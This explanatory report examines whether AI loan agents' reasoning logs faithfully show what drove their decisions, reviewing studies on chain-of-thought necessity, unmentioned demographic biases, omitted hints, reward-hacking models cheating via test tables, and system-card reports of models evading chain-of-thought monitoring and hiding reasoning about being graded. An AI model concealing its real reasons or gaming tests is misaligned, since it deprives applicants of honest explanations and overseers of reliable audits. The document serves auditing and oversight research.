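For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the calculated depth is at most 11,662 operations at full input length. The design permits that many, though the model may manage far fewer. The limit is still high enough to allow a short calculation that never appears in the log. It also depends on the model reasoning in words. If a developer let the model feed its activations back into itself, the depth would be multiplied by the number of hidden steps, and the argument would offer little assurance.

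In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it, however long the input becomes. They prove that if a model's reasoning is replaced with filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on what the reasoning said, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling, however the model was trained. For the task of working out the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is known to be no better than guessing. Small models trained to write down each intermediate arrangement solved this task at every length tested, but their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the text.

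He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition maths, which lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise found that written steps helped only on benchmarks whose problems are inherently sequential.

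These results are good evidence against the view that a chain of thought never affects the answer. They are less useful for judging a particular loan decision, because the proofs concern inputs that grow without limit and don't establish how hard a problem of fixed size must be before a model needs written reasoning to solve it. As He and colleagues point out, the results also don't show that the text is honest or even readable.

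Readability has to be tested separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two such tests from 2025, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by the evaluation group METR, titled *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Both used tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought, and both found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor while still doing the task well. This is encouraging for an auditor reading the log of a difficult decision, but a model that can decide without a chain of thought is not constrained in this way.

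### Altering one step

The most direct way to test whether a written step affects the decision is to make it wrong. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the loan log, this would mean changing line 5 to 42%, deleting lines 6 and 7, and letting the agent finish. If the agent then approves the loan, the altered figure has changed the decision. If it still refuses, it either did not use the altered figure or detected the error.

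Over 21,238 such continuations, errors carried through more often on the sets of questions that the model found harder:

| Questions | Gemma's normal accuracy | Errors that carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison is flawed because the researchers altered numbers in the maths problems but statements in the other two sets. They therefore also altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, where 64.5% of the errors carried through, compared with 3.9% for school maths. When they planted false statements in the school maths problems, only 6.5% carried through. In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%.

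Llama-3.1-8B showed the same broad pattern, with rates from 12.4% on school maths to 65.5% on the puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, carrying errors through in at most 16.8% of cases on any of the three sets, perhaps because its reasoning training had taught it to check itself. The figure for the puzzles is also less certain, because human annotators put Gemma's rate there at 24% in a random sample, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The puzzles still ranked above the exam questions (15%) and school maths (0%).

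The experiment measures how strongly the text constrains what follows. As Jia and Mu stress, it doesn't show whether the text described the model's computation correctly. If putting a false 42% in line 5 doesn't change the loan model's decision, the original line may still have been true but unnecessary.

The result can also depend on how the reasoning is altered. Cox and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought, either with an ellipsis or with reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. In every model, the misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers to one set of easy questions about anachronisms. So a model may be able to reach its answer without its written reasoning, yet still follow bad reasoning that someone supplies. For the loan agent, altering line 5 alone might not change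 the decision, but rewriting lines 5 and 6 to say that the application is within the limit might well produce an approval.

### Two paths from the application to the refusal

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put these ideas into one framework. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Influence can run from P through C to A, or it can go straight from P to A and bypass the reasoning. They ask three things of a faithful chain of thought:

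- **Sufficiency.** The reasoning leaves little doubt about the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low. Lines 4 to 6 pass easily, since anyone who reads them expects a refusal.
- **Completeness.** Once you know the reasoning, the prompt tells you almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. The log fails if two applications with identical lines 4 to 6 can end differently because of something else in the file.
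- **Necessity.** Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A log can have any of these properties without the others. For example, if the model computed the same ratio internally, the loan log could be sufficient and complete without affecting the decision.

To estimate the last two, Jia and colleagues measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, g_t = ‖∂L_A/∂e_t‖, where e_t is the model's numerical representation of token t and L_A measures how improbable the answer is under the model. The share of the total sensitivity that falls on the prompt, Σ_{t∈P} g_t / Σ_t g_t, indicates how much the answer bypasses the reasoning, and the share that falls on the reasoning indicates how much the answer depends on it.

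They checked the measures on two models, using cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful. A more obvious measure of necessity, which blocks the model's access to its reasoning and records how far the answer shifts, ranked the DeepSeek model higher. Two models are weak evidence for trusting any measure, but this failure suggests that auditors could be misled if they test a log simply by deleting it.

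The framework also suggests how to train a model to use the first path. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for a right answer whichever path it took. Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it, in four ways:

- The update mask stops the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt during the learning step.
- The gradient mask leaves that connection in place but prevents learning from strengthening it.
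- With the CoT gradient, only the tokens of the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, it came to rely on the hints but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the hints much more often, and the CoT gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and learned to cheat by using a table of the expected test results. Every method except the gradient mask made the cheating visible in the reasoning, but none of the four stopped it.

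The most promising result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths without hints, using the CoT gradient, the only one of the four methods tried in this experiment. When the researchers later gave the model wrong hints, it followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but it mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases. Ordinary training made such mentions rarer over time. The CoT gradient did not reduce accuracy on normal problems. These are all fairly small models, and nobody has shown that the method works on an agent that reads files and applies a policy. The result does suggest that developers can influence which path a model takes, and a lender could reasonably ask its supplier about this.

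### Is a debt ratio hard enough?

None of these experiments used loan applications, so applying their results to the fictional agent is an extrapolation. The comparison in lines 5 and 6 is easier than many school maths problems, so the necessity argument doesn't show that a modern model would need to write it down. The model could well have decided to refuse before line 4.

The stated reason could still be true. If the model compared the debts with the income internally and then wrote the comparison out, the log names the right factor even though writing it didn't cause the refusal. The applicant would still learn correctly that a lower debt-to-income ratio leads to approval. But an auditor couldn't be sure that the log names the right factor, because if the decision doesn't depend on the written reasons, the model could make the same decision and write different ones.

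Line 4 required harder work. To get 1,840, the agent had to find the debt payments in a bank statement that may list a hundred transactions, judge which ones recur and add them up. If it wrongly counted a one-time payment of 150, that mistake alone decided the case. Written steps are most likely to matter in this part of the task, but the log contains only the total. The model either did the work without writing it down or wrote it in a chain of thought that the lender didn't keep.

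The lender could require the agent to list each payment and the reason for counting it, and have ordinary software add the payments and check the result against the limit. The refusal would then follow from the listed payments, the income and the limit, and the rest of the application could not directly affect the decision. The model could still be wrong or biased about which payments to list.

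## What the log leaves out

Every line of the loan log could be true even if the log left out what the applicant most needs to know, such as whether their name changed the decision. Ordinary software can redo the log's sum and a clerk can check its citations, but neither check would reveal the omission.

To find an omitted factor, a tester has to guess what it might be, change only that factor in many applications, and check whether decisions change even though the log never lists it as a reason.

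### One sentence about religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and gave it pairs of applications with the same finances that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused one version and approved the other without citing religion either time. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both responses, but treated it as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

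A reviewer who read only one of these responses would find a relevant figure and a defensible judgment about it. Reviewers can see the problem only by comparing the two responses.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

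Arcuschin and colleagues call such a factor an unverbalized bias. By "bias" they mean a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Let x⁺ be an application that emphasises the factor and x⁻ one that lacks or reverses it, and let M be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The flipped pairs fall into two groups:

D⁺ = {x : M(x⁺) = 1, M(x⁻) = 0}

D⁻ = {x : M(x⁺) = 0, M(x⁻) = 1}

A factor is an unverbalized bias if the two groups differ in size by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of flipped pairs. Repeating the factor from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it does. If Claude wrote that religion was "not a factor", that would count as citing religion, so the 12.4% may overstate how often Claude acknowledged that religion mattered.

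The figure may also be too low. Claude answered each version only once, so some pairs may have flipped by chance, and we wouldn't expect the reasoning to cite religion when religion made no difference. If all 2,500 pairs counted, the reported significance level implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Some of the 130 may reflect a real effect in the other direction, but many were probably noise.

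### Searching for factors nobody suspected

An auditor could test religion because it is an obvious suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted a method that also finds less obvious factors, using only the model's inputs and outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests factors that might affect a decision, without seeing how the tested model responded.
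2. For each factor, a language model rewrites applications to add it or take it out. A second check drops factors whose rewrites also change something else. It removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides the original applications, and the software drops any factor that its reasoning already cites more than 30% of the time.
4. The tested model decides the rewritten pairs, starting with 20 applications per group and doubling the number at each stage. The software stops testing a factor once the result is clear, or once the model's reasoning cites it too often in flipped pairs.

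The researchers ran this on seven models and three tasks, with 1,336 CVs for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows the loan results.

| Factor that raised approvals, mostly unmentioned | Models | Size of the shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
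| Good English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Gender and race also affected hiring and admissions decisions without being mentioned. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, although Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other features of the rewritten applications might have influenced the direction of these effects. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description didn't mention languages.

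To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method found 85% of these secret biases and always got their direction right. When the researchers instead told the model to state its bias, the method correctly left the factor off its list every time.

These results give defenders of reasoning logs some support. Models cited many of the candidate factors. For loan decisions, the check for mentions removed about 97% of the candidate factors for QwQ-32B, and it removed religion for all six models other than Claude. The effects of unmentioned factors were also small, so most applicants would have received the same decision either way. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds because they used strict statistical thresholds.

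But a high average across factors is weak evidence about the ones that matter most. A model will nearly always cite income in a loan decision. The factors in the table include gender, ethnicity and religion, which a lender has most reason to worry about and whose influence an applicant can't easily detect from a refusal. A shift of 3.7 points means religion decided the outcome for some applicants, and the logs don't show which ones.

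Some mentions of demographic details were denials that they mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned these details far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". An auditor can at least use such a line to decide what to test, but it isn't evidence that the detail was irrelevant.

The method can miss factors that the suggesting model doesn't list, and its loan applications are synthetic. The seven models are older than those a lender would probably use in late 2026, so the individual percentages matter less than the finding that a true statement about a debt ratio can accompany either an approval or a denial.

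Comparing the wording of explanations is a less reliable way to look for bias. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a fixed decision about a person, changed only details such as the name, and asked for an explanation. The explanations differed in length, tone and complexity. But Veldanda tested only whether the absolute differences were above zero, which would be true after almost any rewording. The study therefore doesn't show that changing a name alters an explanation more than a trivial edit would.

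### Comparing influence with mentions

A tester can also take a single case, measure how much each factor affects the answer, and compare that with how often the model's explanations cite it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

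In their full method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions that change or remove one concept at a time. The tested model answers each version 50 times. For a concept C in question x, the causal effect is

CE(x, C) = average over changed versions x′ of D_KL(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x)).

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answer probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The second quantity, EE, is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. A score near 1 means the explanations cite the influential concepts most often. Because each question has only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information across similar questions.

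Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 medical licensing exam questions about hypothetical patients. The ranges are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

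The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions show how the explanations went wrong. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose. All its explanations cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and none cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Without the details about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help.

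Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid such questions when they mention social identity. So the factor a log omits could be learned caution rather than prejudice. Something in a loan application could trigger similar caution, and the agent might then refuse the loan and log ordinary financial reasons.

One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of its explanations cited it, while all of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. An explanation can omit an important factor and name one that hardly mattered. If the loan log did both, the applicant might pay off debts that had little effect on the decision.

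A single faithfulness score can hide omissions that matter to an auditor. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social-bias questions, yet its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's omissions more often concerned safety training. A lender should therefore ask for each factor's effect and mention rate separately.

### From planted hints to retrieved text

Much of the earlier evidence on omission comes from experiments that planted hints in exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes this work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

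Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates aren't inevitable. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The measured rates also depend on the classifier, since three automatic classifiers gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

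A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. The gap could also arise because answers are shorter, and a keyword can appear without the model admitting any influence. The gap still matters for a lender that rents a model and never receives the thinking text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that information can be lost when a provider summarises raw reasoning, and again when someone turns the summary into an explanation for users. A mention rate measured on raw reasoning is therefore weak evidence about a log made from either.

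Planted hints usually appear in the user's message, whereas the loan agent gets its bank statement and payslip through tool calls. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether a hint's location matters. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied a cue about the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

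The researchers then counted how often, among answers that matched the user's leanings, the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, these acknowledgments were less common when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They were also less common with raw material than with a summary. A bank statement is raw material that comes from a tool, so it resembles the condition with the fewest acknowledgments.

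To account for how often the models followed cues at all, Gema and colleagues also calculated

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

This was between 3 and 21 points higher for tool results than for user messages.

Coincidence may explain part of the gap. A model that ignores the cue can still take the user's side for other reasons, in which case there is no tailoring to report. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm side without the cue. But if cues in tool results have less influence, more of the remaining matches will be coincidental. The cues also concerned opinions, which a model may treat differently from details in a financial document. The study gives a lender good reason to test cues inside retrieved documents, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how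 many its own agent would omit.

Reports on recent commercial models suggest that newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there, based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its thinking text, and calls this weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that reasoning about being graded was significant and "not always verbalized". These findings mostly concern misconduct and tests, so they are only indirect evidence about an ordinary loan log.

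### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the cause?

Zaman and Srivastava, who think an omitted hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete, support this view with two experiments.

In the first test, they gave models the same hinted question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. They argue that if a model omits a hint only for brevity, more attempts should eventually produce a mention. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts for the small model Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for any of these three models. For the larger Qwen3-32B, extra attempts raised it with all three kinds of hint.

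A mention in at least one of several logs is weak support for relying on a single log, because each additional log is another chance for a mention. If every log had a 12.4% chance of mentioning religion, the rate from Claude's flipped loan decisions, the chance that at least one of 16 independent logs would mention it is 1 − 0.876¹⁶, or about 88%. But the lender normally keeps only one log, which would probably not mention it.

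The measurement is also weak. The language model that looked for mentions was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged and found only 31% of the real ones, and its false alarms accumulate over 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated some of their other tests on responses with no hint words, but they didn't check the repeated attempts this way.

The repeated attempts could still help an auditor. If one log in ten mentions the applicant's name, an auditor who reads many of them can find that factor and test it. This won't work for factors the logs never mention, as happened with some of the metadata hints, and a name on a bank statement may be more like those hints than like a professor's advice.

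The second experiment gives stronger support to the reply. Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the reasoning written for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

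For the indirect effect, the model gets the original question without the hint, plus the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. With the professor's hint, this reasoning never mentioned the hint but still made the hinted answer significantly more likely in all the small models and tasks, so it was helping to produce the answer.

The same may have happened with Claude's two accounts of the debt ratio. Religion could have changed how the model wrote about the ratio, and that text could have led to the decision. A tester could check this by pairing the reasoning from the approved version with the refused application and measuring whether approval becomes more likely. If it does, the log contributed to the decision and would pass a test that alters its lines. Zaman and Srivastava therefore have a good case that omission alone doesn't make reasoning a rationalization, but an auditor who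 read the log would still learn nothing about any effect of religion.

A reader may miss a fault even when given the complete reasoning. Li and colleagues asked a panel of three language models to judge analyses of security flaws, and gave it the code, the full reasoning and the correct answer. For analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the panel's verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common verdict. Across three tested models, the panel labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other much more often than the panel agreed with either. An automatic reader of loan logs would therefore need to be tested too, even if the logs were complete.

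### Why citations don't fill the gap

Retrieval doesn't solve this problem because a citation can only support a statement that is in the log. If the applicant's name changed the decision and the log never mentions it, a reviewer has no citation to check. Even if lines 4 to 6 each had a supporting document and the model used all of them, the name could still have affected the decision.

The omitted factor may even be in a cited document. Line 4 cites the bank statement for debt payments of 1,840. The same statement shows the names of the applicant and of people who sent money. In tests by Toles and colleagues, such names strongly affected how models classified deposits. Citing the exact rows with the debt payments would be more precise, but it wouldn't show that the model had disregarded the other rows.

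Asking for more thorough citations doesn't reliably help either. Gema and colleagues told their models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how each source shaped the answer, which is close to what a retrieval-grounded log requires. The gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven of the 15 models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in user messages without saying so. Unstated use of tool results clearly fell only in the other three.

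The retrieval record can also help auditors find omissions. If software stores the full text of everything that entered the model's input, a tester can list the details that might have mattered, including those the reasoning ignored. A complete bank statement is therefore more useful for this purpose than a longer list of citations. The tester's list will still be long, because a postcode, an employer or a style of writing can reveal much the same thing as a name.

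### Removing what the log doesn't mention

If a model's explanations don't reliably mention everything that influences its answers, a lender can try to remove the unmentioned factors. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question and explain its answer. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, identifies those the explanation doesn't cite as influences, and rewrites the question without them. The first model then answers the shorter question without seeing its earlier response, and the system keeps only this second answer and explanation.

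In the loan case, the first log cites the debts, the income and the limit. The second model would remove the applicant's name, religion and any other details the log does not cite, and the agent would decide again. Nobody would have to suspect beforehand that religion affected the decision. The method also works with rented models because it needs no access to their weights.

Luo and colleagues tested it on exam questions with planted hints and on social-bias questions like those Matton and colleagues used. The table shows the correlation between influence and mentions, where 1 is best.

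| Questions | Model | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Planted hints | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Social bias | Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The gains on hints are large, but a hint is a single sentence that is easy to remove. On the social-bias questions, which are closer to loan decisions, the gains are smaller and the uncertainty intervals overlap. For Qwen3.5-27B, removal reduced the number of influential but unmentioned concepts from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credited different concepts from one run to the next, so the second explanation could omit a concept that the first had credited.

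The same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, identified the concepts to remove and the concepts used in the correlation scores. Any factor it missed would stay in the question and be left out of the score, so the real improvement may be smaller than measured. The method also does not address reasons the explanation cites that had no effect. Luo and colleagues got better results on this problem by combining removal with splitting each question into parts that the model answers separately.

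For a lender, the greater danger is that the model failed to mention something it should have used. Suppose a note on the bank statement shows that the 150 housing payment was a one-time charge, and the agent overlooked it. The first log wouldn't mention the note, so the second model would delete it. The agent would then decide again without the one detail that could have corrected its mistake, and the new log would match the wrong decision more closely than the first did.

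A lender could limit this risk by keeping both logs and treating a changed decision as a warning. If the agent refuses the full application but approves the shortened one, a detail missing from the first log may have mattered, although the decision could also have changed by chance. A person could then compare the two versions and restore the removed details one at a time to find out whether the difference came from a name, which should not count, or from a relevant note.

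## Whether a decision can be rebuilt and repeated from the record

Even without lines 4 to 6, which the model wrote, the loan log shows that version 3.1 ran, received a bank statement, a payslip and section 4.2, and refused the application. An auditor can try to rebuild the decision from such entries and then rerun the agent to see whether it refuses again, without having to believe the agent's reasons.

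### What the record needs to contain

Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in each trading-agent study they surveyed: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to the intent behind it, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. For example, Alpha Arena, in which models traded cryptocurrency with real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the links from orders to intent. Across the survey, reasoning text was among the easiest elements to find. Order links and records of human intervention each appeared in only a few studies.

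The loan log does poorly on the same test:

| Element | What the loan log has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | Identifiers of three documents and the times of the tool calls | The full text the model received, including the lender's instructions |
| Reasoning | Lines 4 to 6 | The chain of thought, if the provider withholds it |
| Link from action to intent | Line 7, the refusal that software carried out | The rule or person that authorized the agent to refuse |
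| Model version and configuration | "Version 3.1" | The prompt and the settings that control how software picks tokens |
| Human intervention | Nothing | An entry stating that nobody intervened |

The last row matters because a blank could mean that nobody intervened or that the software failed to record it.

Ren and colleagues want an auditor to be able to reproduce a sampled decision from the records, or explain why the new run differs, without consulting the agent's account.

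### Why the same inputs can produce another decision

Replay means running the same model version on the same recorded inputs to see whether the decision repeats. It works well for a program that divides debts by income. It is less reliable for an agent, partly because software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9, about one run in ten will pick a different token. Developers can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. They can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices.

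These settings don't remove all variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of its additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on that token.

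The model may also change. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update hosted models, so a firm may be running a different configuration from the one it validated. Providers also retire old models, and customers can then no longer replay decisions made with them. A lender that runs an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights.

Finally, the search may return different text because the lender has revised its policy or added documents to the index. The lender can store the text the agent retrieved and supply it again during the replay. But the agent writes its own search queries, and if it writes a different one during the replay, the stored text may not include what that query would have found.

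### How often financial agents repeat a decision

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared 2,957 runs of seven models on two sets of invented cases. In the first set, the agent decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a transaction alert. In the second, it decided whether to repair a faulty data record, quarantine it or send it to a person. The table shows the share of cases in which every run gave the same decision, and the share in which every run called the same tools in the same order. It leaves out one small model that never called a tool.

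| Model | Runs per case | Same decision, alerts | Same decision, data errors | Same tools, alerts | Same tools, data errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (local) | 8 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (local) | 8 | 86% | 84% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | not included | 41% | not included |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 84% | 44% | 26% |
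| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 64% | 44% | 20% |

The small local models gave repeatable results more often on the alerts, even though they had eight runs in which to differ and the other models had three. The reason may be their settings rather than their size. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later analysis that covers many of the same runs, reports that the local models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The Gemini models had no seed, and the requests to Claude omitted the temperature setting by mistake.

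Fixed settings did not guarantee the same decision either. On one data error, Qwen called the same five tools in all eight runs, but the recorded decision was to quarantine in seven runs and to repair in one. This example is uncertain, because a software fault sometimes replaced an unreadable answer with a default decision.

Ren and colleagues quote older figures from *Replayable Financial Agents*: more than 4,700 runs, frontier models that were 50% to 96% repeatable, and small models that were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. Khatchadourian has since dropped a third task, about portfolio limits, because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The 50%, 96% and 20% figures all came from that task. The corrected paper also withdraws the suggestion that models trade accuracy for repeatability.

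A repeatable model can still be wrong. Qwen gave the same decision in all eight runs of every alert, but matched Khatchadourian's labels only 38% of the time. It chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, although only 10 of the 50 had that label. A model that gives most cases the same answer will often give the same answer when a case is rerun. No independent expert checked the labels, so the 38% is only a rough guide to accuracy.

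In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases from the same two tasks. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for their case. This measure is more lenient than the one in the table, because a case still scores 67% when one run differs from the other two. If no case produced three different decisions, all three runs agreed in about 85% of Terra's cases and 83% of Sonnet's, which is within the range of the older models.

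The steps behind the decisions varied much more. When Khatchadourian compared the tools called, their exact inputs and their results, only 52% of Terra's runs and 45% of Sonnet's followed the most common path. In three runs of one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and escalated each time. Its search for past repairs found nothing in one run, but in the other two it used different search words and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

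The loan agent could vary in the same way. On replay, it might search for "maximum debt ratio", find a different section of the policy, and still refuse the loan. An auditor who compared only the two refusals would think the decision had repeated, even though line 6 now cited a different section.

### What a failed replay shows

Suppose an examiner replays a refused loan application and the agent approves it. The difference could come from sampling, a new model version or a changed input, so the approval doesn't show that the log was false or altered, or that the original refusal was wrong. If the lender kept the full input and the exact configuration, and still has the same model, the examiner can rule out the last two causes and attribute the difference to sampling.

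It would matter to the applicant if only one of the two runs ended in refusal. The agent had the same bank statement and policy in both runs, and the ratio was over the limit both times, so the ratio could be at most part of the explanation. The lender could hardly tell the applicant that 46% was too high when the same agent, given the same figures, might have approved the loan.

A single replay is weak evidence, whether or not it repeats the original decision. If the agent refuses this application 70% of the time, one replay will appear to confirm the refusal seven times out of ten. Even 20 refusals in 20 independent replays would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an approval rate of up to about 14%. An examiner therefore needs to measure the refusal rate over repeated replays with the ratio at 46%. The examiner can then change the ratio, measure again and see whether the difference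 is larger than chance would explain.

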